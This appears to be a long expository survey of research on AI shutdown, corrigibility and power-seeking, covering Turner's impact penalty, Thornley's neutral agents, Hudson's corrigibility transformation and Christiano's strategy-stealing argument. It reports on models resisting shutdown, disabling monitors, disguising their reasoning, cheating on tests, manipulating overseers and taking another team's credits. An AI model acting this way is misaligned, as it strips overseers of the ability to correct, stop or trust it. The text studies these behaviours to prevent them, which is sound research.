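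Benavoli and colleagues also allow for people who can't rank every pair of options. A laboratory director who cares about both cost and safety may be unable to say whether a cheap, flammable electrolyte is better than an expensive, stable one. If a questionnaire forces a choice, the director may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. An agent that assumes the director has a complete ranking will mistake this for unreliability, which gives it a reason to defer less. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report that they can't compare the options. The proposal is relevant to language models because developers often train them on forced choices between two answers, but it doesn't address people's real mistakes.

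Benavoli and colleagues start from a result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get them to press it. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

Benavoli and colleagues make the agent's preference depend on the instruction, so that it prefers to stop if told to stop and to continue otherwise. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. If obedience had only a finite value, however, a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh it. They therefore give the shutdown instruction strict priority. The agent compares its options first by obedience and considers the task only to break ties.

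*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. It proves that no single reward function can meet all its conditions for corrigibility in every setting where an agent can shut down, tamper with its rewards or cause a catastrophe. It proposes an agent with several rewards and ranks the safety rewards strictly above the task reward.

A strict priority doesn't depend on uncertainty, so it could keep an agent obedient even after the agent became sure of its goal. But expecting to learn something would no longer be the agent's reason for obeying. The priority would also have to cover attempts to stop people from giving the instruction, or the agent could avoid the switch as Carey's agent does. And if the priority covered every risk of disobedience, the electrolyte agent might give up all its research to make a missed shutdown request very slightly less likely.

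Another proposal puts the incompleteness in the agent's own preferences, training it to be neutral about how long it runs.

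## Designing agents that do not seek extra options for themselves

An agent with no interest in extra options would have no reason to take them from people. Researchers first tried to build such agents by penalizing changes in what an agent was able to do. Later proposals remove only the agent's interest in avoiding shutdown or correction, and let it build up its abilities. The difference matters most when a task needs more money, time or computing power.

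### Penalizing changes in what the agent can do

Turner, who introduced POWER, also developed attainable utility preservation, which his 2022 dissertation describes. Designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and needn't resemble anything people want. Before acting, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of these goals if it took the action, and how well it could achieve them if it did nothing. It then scores the action a as follows:

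score(a) = R(a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

R(a) is the reward from the task, Qᵢ is the highest total reward the agent could get for auxiliary goal i, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The formula uses absolute differences, so it penalizes the agent as much for gaining ability as for losing it.

Suppose the electrolyte agent has two auxiliary goals, making dyes and forecasting the weather, and could score 10 on each if it did nothing. The numbers are invented.

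| Action | Task reward | Dyes | Weather | Average change | Score if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the planned experiment | 4 | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| Run it and disable the off switch | 5 | 14 | 13 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Run it on a second cluster | 6 | 12 | 18 | 5 | 3.5 |

With the penalty, the agent uses the equipment it has instead of taking the second cluster, as it otherwise would. The designers don't have to mention the off switch for the penalty to discourage disabling it, because an agent that nobody can stop is better able to make dyes or forecast the weather.

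Turner's baseline for comparison is doing nothing at that moment. An agent that instead compares the world with how it was when the agent started has a reason to prevent changes that people make. An agent that compares it with what would have happened if the agent had never acted may undo its own good work, for example by finding an electrolyte and then destroying the results. Turner's baseline removes both incentives, but it also removes the agent's reason to clean up after itself, because once the agent has left a valve open, doing nothing leaves it open too.

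Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, is based on states of the world instead of goals. It compares how easily the agent could reach each state from its actual position and from a baseline, and penalizes the average loss. Smashing a beaker incurs a penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which that beaker is intact. But the measure ignores gains, so the agent receives no penalty for gaining a second cluster or disabling its off switch. The penalty therefore discourages irreversible damage but does not reduce the agent's interest in options.

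In small grid environments, agents with Turner's penalty completed their tasks and left an off switch alone. The dissertation extends the method to larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die out.

The penalty works badly when the task requires resources. If the experiment can't run without the second cluster, the agent in the table will take the cluster when λ is below 1.2 and do nothing when λ is above 1.2. The penalty is the same whether the director granted the cluster or the agent broke into it, because the formula measures only how much the agent's abilities change, not whether it had permission.

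### Why ordinary preferences lead to interference

More recent work on shutdown focuses on the agent's preferences. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems about the problems ordinary preferences cause. In the first, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Its choice affects only the probability that the button is pressed, not what happens afterward.

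Suppose the agent values the results it expects at 10 if it keeps running and 4 if it shuts down, and the shutdown button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone. Leaving it alone has an expected value of 7. If interfering would cut the chance of a press to 10 per cent, interfering has an expected value of 9.4, so the agent would interfere. For the same reason, an agent that valued shutting down more than running would try to get the button pressed.

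The theorem doesn't require numerical values. It rests on six assumptions, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out. The two that matter most in this example are that the agent likes a higher chance of whatever it prefers and that it doesn't care about interfering with the button as such. The others concern consistency and planning, for example that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it plans by predicting its own later choices.

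The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often care whether the button is pressed. According to the third, agents patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence whether it is pressed later, and more patient agents will make larger ones. An electrolyte agent that cared about next year's results as much as this week's might give up a good deal of this week's work to stay on.

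Thornley treats the theorems as a guide for designers. To be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, designers must be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' assumptions. They can therefore ask of each assumption whether they could train a useful agent to violate it and whether that would help. At first glance, he found no assumption for which both answers were clearly yes.

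### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's eventual proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to the moment the agent shuts down. This gives up completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. The electrolyte agent would prefer testing nine compounds in a month to testing six in a month, but it would have no preference between either of these and testing forty in a year.

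This is different from indifference. Someone indifferent between two outcomes will choose the first if you add a dollar to it, but Thornley's agent could still have no preference if the month's total rose from nine compounds to ten. By his definition, an agent reliably chooses what it prefers and chooses at random when it has no preference.

An agent that chose at random between accepting and resisting shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley replies that, outside simple simulations, a competent agent will never be certain how long it will run. If it resists, it might still be shut down early, and if it accepts, it might still carry on. Both choices leave the same lengths possible, so the agent can prefer one to the other. He argues that it won't give anything up to shift probability from one length to another, just as a customer with no preference between ice-cream flavours won't bribe the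 seller to rig the wheel that picks one.

In his main example, a misaligned agent cares only about making paperclips. It can give up one paperclip to make early shutdown much less likely.

| | Accept shutdown | Resist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paperclips if it stops after one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it stops after two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of running for two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

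An agent that maximizes the average will resist shutdown. Thornley's neutral agent instead compares the choices at each length separately. Resisting gives it one fewer paperclip at both lengths, so it accepts shutdown. This argument works only if resisting uses resources the agent could have put toward its goal. Thornley thinks it almost always will, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power.

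Neutrality doesn't stop an agent from gathering resources. Thornley derives a stronger rule, under which the agent adds up its expected utility for each possible length of time it might run, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent can either earn its user $1 now or invest, which earns nothing now and $3 at the next step if the agent is still running. Earning now gives $1 whether the agent runs for one step or two, for a sum of $2. Investing gives $0 and $3, for a sum of $3, so the agent invests. It behaves like someone who saves for next year but is certain that nothing they do will affect when they die.

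Under this rule, the electrolyte agent would apply for more computing time on the cluster if that helped its work enough across the possible lengths of its run. But it wouldn't spend five minutes on a form asking to run until December instead of June, because filling it out would take time from its work and change only how long it ran. If the laboratory wanted a longer project, someone there would have to extend it.

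A neutral agent can also be more reckless than an ordinary one. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can add $1 to its user's account by working or $2 by stealing. If it steals, people will almost certainly shut it down before it can earn a further $100. An ordinary maximizer works, because working earns about $100 on average and stealing about $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more than working whether shutdown comes early or late. The prospect of shutdown helped to deter an agent from taking power in the calculation based on Carlsmith's account, but it would not deter the neutral agent.

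Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is a good answer when someone can repay the money, but a weaker one when the agent's first bad decision does lasting damage.

### When neutral agents might still block shutdown

A neutral agent could block shutdown by accident. In Thornley's example, it builds a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He recommends several separate ways to switch an agent off. The agent might also create other agents to help with its work. Exact copies would share its neutrality, and he thinks that training capable helpers that lack it would take an effort people could watch for. Both problems become harder to manage as an agent acquires more equipment and more places to run.

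Another exception arises when the agent would learn something about itself by staying on. Suppose the paperclip agent would take successful resistance as a sign of its own power and then expect to make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. Accepting shutdown gives it 1 or 3 paperclips, depending on the length, and resisting gives it 0 or 10. Neither choice is better at both lengths, so the agent may resist.

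Thornley expects the agent to make only a feeble attempt to keep running, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of its power. In his example, the attempt raises the chance of running for two steps from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent. He also expects such evidence to matter less as the agent learns how powerful it is.

Finally, a neutral agent may have a reason to commit itself in advance. Suppose a coin toss will determine how much money the agent can make later. The agent could build a robot that will protect it from shutdown if the toss goes well. This would raise the average profit of long runs, because a larger share of them would follow a favorable toss. In Thornley's example, the agent builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs $1. Developers would therefore need to make such commitments expensive, which is harder if the agent already controls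 many resources.

### Training agents to vary how long they run

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward designed to produce neutrality on simple agents moving around a grid. The agent goes through the same environment many times and earns less for repeating a length. If it collects a coin of value c on run i, its reward is:

d^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

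Here d is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. Dividing by m lets the agent earn as much reward from a short run with a small coin as from a long run with a large one.

Suppose there are two lengths, d is 0.9, and the agent always collects as much reward as it can. It gets a reward of 1 for its first run. For its second run, it gets 0.95 if the length is the same and 1.05 if it is different. After ten long runs in a row, it gets 0.59 for another long run and 1.69 for a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then do as well as possible at that length.

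In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) examined whether this behaviour carries over to new environments. They used two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 small grids for 100 million steps, then tested them on 200 new grids. Each grid contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the problem and tested it on 1,000 others with different coin values.

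The usefulness score is the share of the available coin value that an agent collects, given how long it runs. The neutrality score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same run length and 1 if it chooses each of two run lengths half the time.

| Agent | Reward in training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | Varies the length | 0.742 | 0.747 |
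| A2C | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | Varies the length | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama | Varies the length | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The agents on the grids were still some way from choosing each length equally often. An agent that chose one length almost four times in five would have a neutrality score of about 0.75. These agents were less useful than ordinary agents on the training grids but, to the researchers' surprise, more useful on new grids. The researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

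A further test, closer to the real concern, gave the language model the option of influencing a human overseer, which would raise its expected reward but reduce oversight. The alternative gave a higher reward at each length and kept the oversight in place. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer in 91 per cent of 100 prompts, and the model trained to vary its length did so in 47 per cent. A fully neutral agent would never do so, but a model that had learned to choose at random between two options would do so about half the time. The test therefore can't distinguish partial neutrality from random choice.

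None of these environments tests how a neutral agent gathers resources. The only resource the agent can acquire is time, since the coins are its goal and collecting one doesn't help it collect more.

### What neutrality costs, and conditional preferences as an alternative

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that the usefulness score hides a large loss. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long one. An ordinary agent always presses the delay button and collects 4, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 3. Both get the highest usefulness score. If the long-run coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 and still get the highest score.

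Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not paying their taxes. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from everyday usefulness. They rely on Thornley's argument that an agent facing real uncertainty would stop choosing lengths at random and would invest for the future. This reasonably answers the coin example but doesn't help with the theft, where ignoring the risk of shutdown costs the user about $97 on average. Hudson adds that such an agent treats even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Designers can give unlikely lengths less weight, but the weights can't change with the agent's actions, because neutrality requires the agent to ignore how its actions affect the likelihood of each length.

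Thorstad instead proposes a conditional preference, like that of the dog that drops its find when told. He questions the assumption that an agent doesn't care in itself whether it interferes with its shutdown button. In his version of Thornley's model, a person can first ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing could end badly, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also distinguish interfering after a request from interfering without one.

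Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train agents to dislike tampering with a shutdown button. Thorstad answers that developers would need to train this particular dislike only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He shows how an agent could avoid the theorem's conclusion, but offers no training method or experiment.

A conditional preference, like a strict priority on obedience, would have to cover attempts to stop people from making the request. Otherwise the agent might learn to avoid being asked, just as a dog that drops food on command may learn to eat where its owner can't see. When a task requires resources, the agent will respect people's wishes about using them only if it cares about those wishes too.

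### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson presented the corrigibility transformation at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. It takes almost any goal and constructs a version that accepts correction through approved channels. The original goal must not value its own survival for its own sake. The construction has four steps:

1. Alongside each action, let the agent choose whether to accept or refuse any update people send. Refusing costs nothing, so the agent has no reason to pay for another way of blocking updates.
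2. For each action, estimate how well the agent would do by its original goal if it took that action and refused updates.
3. Pay the agent this estimate as its reward as soon as it selects the action, whether it accepts updates or not. Train it to care only about this immediate reward.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

In Hudson's example, an agent on a grid is heading for a target. The direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the route would disable the tile. The following values are invented and assume a bonus of 0.1.

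| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Go directly, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept updates | 8 | 8.1 |

With its original goal, the agent goes directly to the target and refuses to shut down. If developers only banned refusal, it would press the button first, because that is worth 8 and going directly is worth 5. With the new goal, it goes directly to the target and accepts shutdown if asked.

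Hudson proves that the new goal causes no loss of performance before the first update request, as long as the same action has the same results whichever goal the agent holds. Giving the agent its reward before its action takes effect also removes its incentive to tamper with its own goal or reward. But the transformation doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates when doing so has no downside for the agent, so developers must make sure that blocking always has some downside. An extension penalizes agents for creating other agents that resist correction, but it assumes that developers already know which actions would create them.

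In the first of two grid experiments, an agent had to disable an unauthorized source of shutdown signals but leave an authorized one working. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did. In the second experiment, an agent picked fruit and could receive an update telling it to leave unripe fruit alone. Here, giving agents a large reward for updates worked about as well as the transformed goal, except that these agents often ignored ripe fruit and went looking for an update.

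Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had to write code for tests they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning, and the models were told that it would shut them down if it found a plan to cheat.

| Behaviour, averaged over three models | Goal: pass the tests | Same goal, told they can disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
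|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models almost entirely stopped resisting the monitor but cheated as much as before, as expected from a method that changes only how an agent treats correction. The results show that models can act on a description of such a goal, much as clearer instructions reduced resistance in the shutdown tests. They are weaker evidence of what a model would do after training on the goal. Hudson expects such training to be more reliable than a prompt.

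An agent with a transformed goal wants resources as much as before, except those it would have used to block updates. It also judges every action as if its original goal would stay in place. The electrolyte agent might therefore sign a three-year supply contract in March even though the laboratory planned to retrain it in June. It would accept the retraining, but the laboratory would still have to pay for the contract.

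Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone can request an update, or may block updates as an unintended side effect. Hudson suggests adding incentives for caution and points to earlier work by Turner and colleagues. Penalizing changes in the agent's ability could limit the damage, but it would bring back the problem of tasks that legitimately need more resources.

### What developers tell their models

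Anthropic and OpenAI also give their models written rules about power and resources. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model not to seek or keep power in unauthorized ways, and not to undermine people's ability to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. It also asks Claude to be willing to refuse power it shouldn't have. The autumn 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to pursue certain aims as ends in themselves, including self-preservation, avoiding shutdown, and accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources.

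Both sets of rules allow for tasks that need resources. The electrolyte agent could ask for more computing time and use whatever the director granted. Turner's penalty would be the same whether the time was granted or stolen, while a rule about authorization distinguishes the two cases.

A rule against gathering resources as an end in itself covers fewer cases than a rule about authorization. In the cloud budget test, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits because its job required them, not for their own sake, so only the authorization rule clearly forbids the transfer. OpenAI's document handles such cases separately, by requiring agents to stay within an agreed scope.

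Written rules work only if the model follows them under pressure. In *Instrumental Choices*, most of the agents that took shortcuts had already opened a document that stated the policy or its limits.

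## Gathering flexible influence on people's behalf

An agent that takes only the resources its task requires could put its owners at a disadvantage if other AI systems are gathering as much as they can. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano examines when it could work to instead have AI systems compete for resources on people's behalf and let people decide later how to use the resources.

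He starts from a world in which people control 99 per cent of resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1 per cent. He hopes people could keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future, which they could if the strategy-stealing assumption held. This is the assumption that for any strategy the unaligned AI might use to shape the future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence.

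The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. A rival whose goal is to make paperclips can plan for that from the start. If an AI working for people could gather only things suited to one final goal, it would have to guess that goal or wait for people to decide. Money and computing power let it compete while they decide. The proposal relies on instrumental convergence, because if resources help with almost any final goal, they will probably help with whichever one people choose.

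Flexibility can be a disadvantage. In the earlier furnace example, an agent that was sure of its needs did better with specialized equipment. The paperclip maximizer can specialize in the same way, but undecided people can't do so without committing themselves. The assumption holds only if this disadvantage is small, which is more plausible early on, when a paperclip maximizer and an undecided person would both want power stations and computer chips.

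### The argument from symmetric games

Christiano takes the central idea from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' shares always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if its rules treat every player alike. Suppose a symmetric unit-sum game has a hundred players, one working for the rival and 99 for people. If the 99 all use the rival's policy, all hundred players are in the same position, so each can expect a hundredth of the total and people can expect 99 per cent.

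The same reasoning works for any coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. The coalition divides itself into k − 1 groups, each as large as everyone outside it, and each group copies the outsiders. Taylor's theorem takes the other coalitions' policies as given, so people would need to know or be able to work out what the rival is doing.

A minority has no such protection. In one of Taylor's examples, each player picks an action, and only those who pick the most popular one share the prize. Suppose 60 of 100 players secretly agree on one of ten actions, chosen at random. Each of the other 40 has a one in ten chance of picking the same action, and would then receive at most a fiftieth of the prize, so together they can expect at most 8 per cent of it. Copying the majority's method doesn't help, because 40 players who agree on an action can't make it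 the most popular. If unaligned systems came to control most of the world's resources, people would be in the minority and the argument would not apply to them.

Christiano offers looser reasons for thinking that the real world, though not a symmetric game, might be close enough to one. He argues that decisions made now mostly affect whose preferences will shape the future, or whether humanity survives. They hardly affect what a future civilization could achieve, because that depends mostly on distant stars, and reaching them a few decades later makes little difference over astronomical periods. People gain influence over the future largely by controlling resources. An aligned AI could earn money exactly as an unaligned one would, but put it into a different account.

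### What keeps the shares equal

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the argument with a hedge fund that has $1 million and accidentally gives $100,000 of it to a competitor. The fund can split its remaining $900,000 into nine funds of the competitor's size and have each follow the competitor's strategy. All ten then have the same expected return, so the original fund keeps 90 per cent of the money.

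The split matters because a strategy that works for a small fund may not work for a large one. Suppose the competitor earns 10 per cent a year by buying undervalued companies. Nine imitators would use up the bargains faster and might push the return down to 6 per cent for all ten funds. But if the competitor had already bought the best companies, the imitators would earn less than it did.

Suppose people own 90 units of resources and an unaligned AI owns 10. Both earn 10 per cent a year and reinvest everything, so people's share stays at 90 per cent. The table shows what happens if people, but not the AI, also have to spend resources on things such as protecting themselves. The numbers are invented.

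| Cost that only people bear | People's share after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Half their resources, once, at the start | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1.8 units every year | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| 2 per cent of their resources every year | 88% | 78% | 59% |

The last two losses are the same in the first year. A fixed loss soon becomes tiny relative to people's growing resources, and in the long run it does no more harm than losing 18 units at the start. A loss that grows with their resources permanently lowers their growth rate, so their share eventually falls towards zero. Their share falls much faster when the difference in growth rates is larger. If the rival tripled its resources every year while people doubled theirs, people's share would fall from 90 to about 14 per cent in ten years.

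These figures depend on each side keeping what it earns. They also depend on people's AI matching the rival's returns, and *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives two reasons to doubt that it can. People may not know the rival's strategy; investment firms, for example, keep theirs secret. Or they may know it but be unable to carry it out, just as a human Go player can't search through as many moves as a computer program.

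Christiano answered the first worry in the discussion below his essay. He imagines people's AI finding a strategy in whatever way the rival found one, rather than by spying on the rival. In game theory, "strategy stealing" means using a strategy the other player could have used. This answer makes the second worry more important, because people would need an AI that plans as well as the rival does and works for them.

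Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned in the same discussion how people would end up in this position. If nobody can build aligned AI but companies deploy powerful systems anyway, he expects unaligned systems to get most of the resources. A large human majority fits a narrower case, in which developers have mostly solved alignment and a few unaligned systems appear by accident or because someone wanted them. In that case people might not need to copy anybody, because, as Christiano notes, a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad.

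### Goals that are easier to pursue

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considers a failure of AI alignment the most important. For example, if every capable AI system that developers could build ended up wanting paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for anyone who wanted paperclips but useless to everyone else.

Lukas Finnveden, who sorted the failures into groups in the discussion, describes part of this problem as the difficulty of checking an AI's progress. Developers can more easily train an AI towards a goal if they can measure progress towards it. The electrolyte laboratory can measure how much charge a battery holds, but would find it much harder to measure whether an agent had left the staff in a good position to decide what they wanted in ten years' time.

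Institutions may have the same bias. A company or government department can reward people for this quarter's sales more easily than for wise decisions, so organizations built around simple measures may grow faster than others. Christiano worries less about this than about AI. He argues that most of a company's influence goes to its employees and shareholders as wages and dividends, and that bureaucracies are bad at defending themselves.

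Christiano also imagines that people might be easier to convert to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to subtler values. Supporters of the simple ideology could then gain influence through persuasion in a way that others couldn't. This failure could happen even with aligned AI, since people could use it to do the persuading.

### The cost of keeping people safe

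An AI that leaves final decisions to people has to keep those people alive and able to think clearly, because their conclusions determine what it should eventually do. The instruction "do what this person wants" specifies a goal only while the person is there to want something. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, has its goal in its own software, so it can store copies in several places, and any surviving copy would still try to make paperclips.

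The rival can exploit this difference. In Christiano's examples, it threatens to release an engineered plague or wrecks ecosystems that people need. People's AI can't make the same threat in return, because the rival has no population that needs food, clean air and medicine every day. It can threaten the chip factories and power supplies that the rival depends on, and Christiano notes that this dependence could turn out to be the greater weakness.

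As the table suggests, it matters whether the resources needed for protection stay fixed or grow. Feeding and housing a stable population takes a nearly fixed amount, so it would matter less and less as an AI-driven economy grew. But if the rival could build ten times as many weapons after ten times as much growth, people might have to keep spending the same fraction of their resources on protection, as in the last row. In some areas, such as engineered disease, attack may also take far fewer resources than defence.

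Manipulation could be harder to guard against. If an AI does whatever Paul wants, Christiano writes, someone could interfere with it as effectively by changing what Paul wants as by killing him. Paul could protect himself by talking to others only under strict controls. Christiano thinks people might accept physical isolation from a dangerous threat but would find it much harder to be isolated from one another. Such isolation might also defeat the purpose of waiting, since people usually work out what they value partly by talking.

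He considers the extreme remedy of putting some people into cold storage and reviving them when the competition is over. He thinks this could work but almost certainly won't be necessary, and that most people would hate a world that required it. It would protect the values of the people in storage, but they would give up nearly everything else they care about in the meantime.

### Threats, scruples and coordination

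Taylor's game has a fixed total, so nobody can gain by destroying part of it. In the real world, threatening to destroy things can be a bargaining tool. In Christiano's example, a minority with 1 per cent of the influence threatens to destroy the world unless it receives half. The minority risks 1 percentage point to gain 49. Nobody would believe the same threat from the majority, because it would be risking 99 points to gain 1. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is but can imagine it being a big deal.

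A rival that doesn't care whether the world survives could also use profitable technologies that are too dangerous for anyone else. Finnveden adds that small groups have less reason to pay for things that benefit everyone, such as reducing the risk of extinction. If only people pay for these things, they have another expense that the rival avoids.

People also want to spend some of their resources. If people with 99 per cent of resources invest a tenth of them in the long-run future while an AI with 1 per cent invests everything, the AI makes about 9 per cent of the total investment. Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage and suggests that the majority could recover some of it by taxing savers. In terms of the table, the advantage is one-time if people set aside a fixed sum and then reinvest all their earnings, but not if they keep spending the same fraction of their earnings each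 year.

Scruples have a similar effect. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario with commentary, observes that an aligned AI trained to leave important decisions to people would act more slowly and would have to give up plans that broke laws or norms, while a misaligned AI could act alone. According to the commentary, the aligned AI also has two advantages. It doesn't have to maintain a false story about itself, and people who recognize that it is aligned will support it, including with their computing power. That support lets it overtake more capable rivals in the scenario, but a single fictional scenario isn't evidence of how likely that is.

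Flexibility can also make it harder for people to cooperate. Two AI systems with precisely stated goals could agree on a compromise goal and then both pursue it. People who haven't decided what they want can't easily do this, because they would have to share the resources now and argue about their use later. A coalition of unaligned systems might therefore work together more efficiently than the human majority.

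Christiano thinks people have adequate ways to handle this. They could divide the proceeds of a joint project fairly, set up votes that can overrule certain uses, or hold a lottery for control of the whole. In a lottery among ten equal groups, each would exchange a guaranteed tenth for a one in ten chance of everything, and they could agree on limits before anyone knew who would win. He admits that many of these arrangements work much better among people who trust one another or expect to want similar things. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, is less confident that good governance is easy to achieve.

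### Decisions that may not wait

The case for flexible influence depends on people losing little by deciding later. Dai points out that some important decisions may have to come early, before people and their AI systems have done much thinking, as measured by computation used rather than calendar time. One reason is that committing first can help in bargaining, as when the laboratory in the solvent example gained by binding itself to a price before the supplier chose. An agent that works out what its rival will do before making its own commitment may lose the chance to commit first.

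Finnveden replies that only some kinds of thinking would use up this time. An AI could spend years designing better cooling for computers without learning anything relevant to such bargains, so people could still put the bargains off. He acknowledges that competing with other AI systems on Earth might teach it something relevant. These concerns are speculative, since they involve deals with distant civilizations, but delay can be a problem in simpler cases too. If a rival is about to occupy the only site for a power station, people have to decide now whether they want it.

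Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to use as a default while looking for ways it could fail. In a later poll on the forum, 23 people estimated the probability that the assumption was a good enough approximation to act on. The median was 28 per cent, and 18 people put it below 50 per cent. The sample was small and self-selected, but the respondents knew the argument.

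### Wei Dai's objection and Christiano's reply

Christiano wants an AI that competes on people's behalf to be corrigible and to serve what he calls their short-term preferences. Dai argues that this conflicts with competing successfully. People make mistakes, and an AI that defers to them even when they are mistaken will do worse than one that works out what they ultimately want and plans for it directly, especially if unaligned systems are ready to exploit the errors. Failing to understand a subtle strategy is one such mistake, so an AI that takes only actions its user can understand can't match a rival whose plans no person could follow.

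Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may know that the program is taking the better positions but be unable to stop it. The only remedy is to let another program choose every move, playing directly to win regardless of the player's own ideas about how to play.

Christiano replied that he meant instructions closer to making the user money and ensuring that the user stays in control of any resulting company and its profits, rather than preferences like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable." The user sets the aim, and the AI uses everything it knows to choose the means.

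Dai wasn't satisfied, because Christiano's earlier writing had described AI systems that learned much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in a narrow sense when he argued that an AI would be safe and in a broad sense when he argued that it could compete. Christiano explained that the narrow systems were only a step in training a more capable one, and conceded that he had used the terms inconsistently in one earlier post.

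Christiano mainly clarified that he meant preferences on reflection, roughly what people would want if they could think the matter through properly. "Short-term" describes what the preferences are about, such as who controls a company next year, though people may care about those things because of their later effects. Abram Demski, another participant, had asked whether such an AI would conclude that people wanted to live on candy. It wouldn't, because on reflection people judge tonight's dinner partly by its effect on their health. Christiano thinks a wish like "keep me in control" has to be read this way, since users often can't tell whether they are in control.

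This largely answers the objection about competitiveness. An AI that knew which resources would be useful could gather them even if its user had never heard of them, because a user who understood the situation would want it to.

But it makes the arrangement's safety depend on the AI's judgement. Suppose the laboratory's director orders the agent to stop trading, and the agent concludes that on reflection she would want it to continue. Dai points out that an agent that followed its estimate of her reflective preferences would resist her actual attempt to shut it down, whether or not the estimate was correct. The estimate could be wrong because the agent reasons badly about how people reflect, or because it starts from a mistaken picture of what she believes. This is much like Arbital's objection to an agent that stays on because it expects to learn the right goal for itself.

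Christiano answered that serving people's reflective preferences is different from being corrigible. He expected that an AI that understood people and arguments like this one well would usually be right if it decided not to obey. He also wrote that developers might want to always enforce corrigibility, even where people would not want it on reflection, to guard against errors. He agreed that the main danger is an AI that isn't trying to do the right thing.

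Enforcing obedience to actual orders is safer, but it brings back some of the disadvantage Dai described. Its size depends on how often people intervene. In the earlier example, if the director stopped the agent for one month every year and so lost a twelfth of its annual return, people's share would fall from 90 to about 81 per cent over a century. An agent that had to wait for approval of each trade might fall behind within weeks. An off switch therefore puts people at less of a disadvantage than approving every decision, unless the rival can do serious damage while the agent is off.

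### Resources whose use people cannot follow

If people leave the choice of means to an AI, they may come to own things they don't understand, but this needn't end their control. Someone who holds an index fund, which buys a small part of every large company, rarely knows what those companies are doing, but can sell the fund and spend the money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a list of research projects by someone who co-wrote a paper on how humanity could slowly lose influence, reports that readers of the paper suggested people could keep pace with AI systems by owning a share of the economy, much as index-fund investors do.

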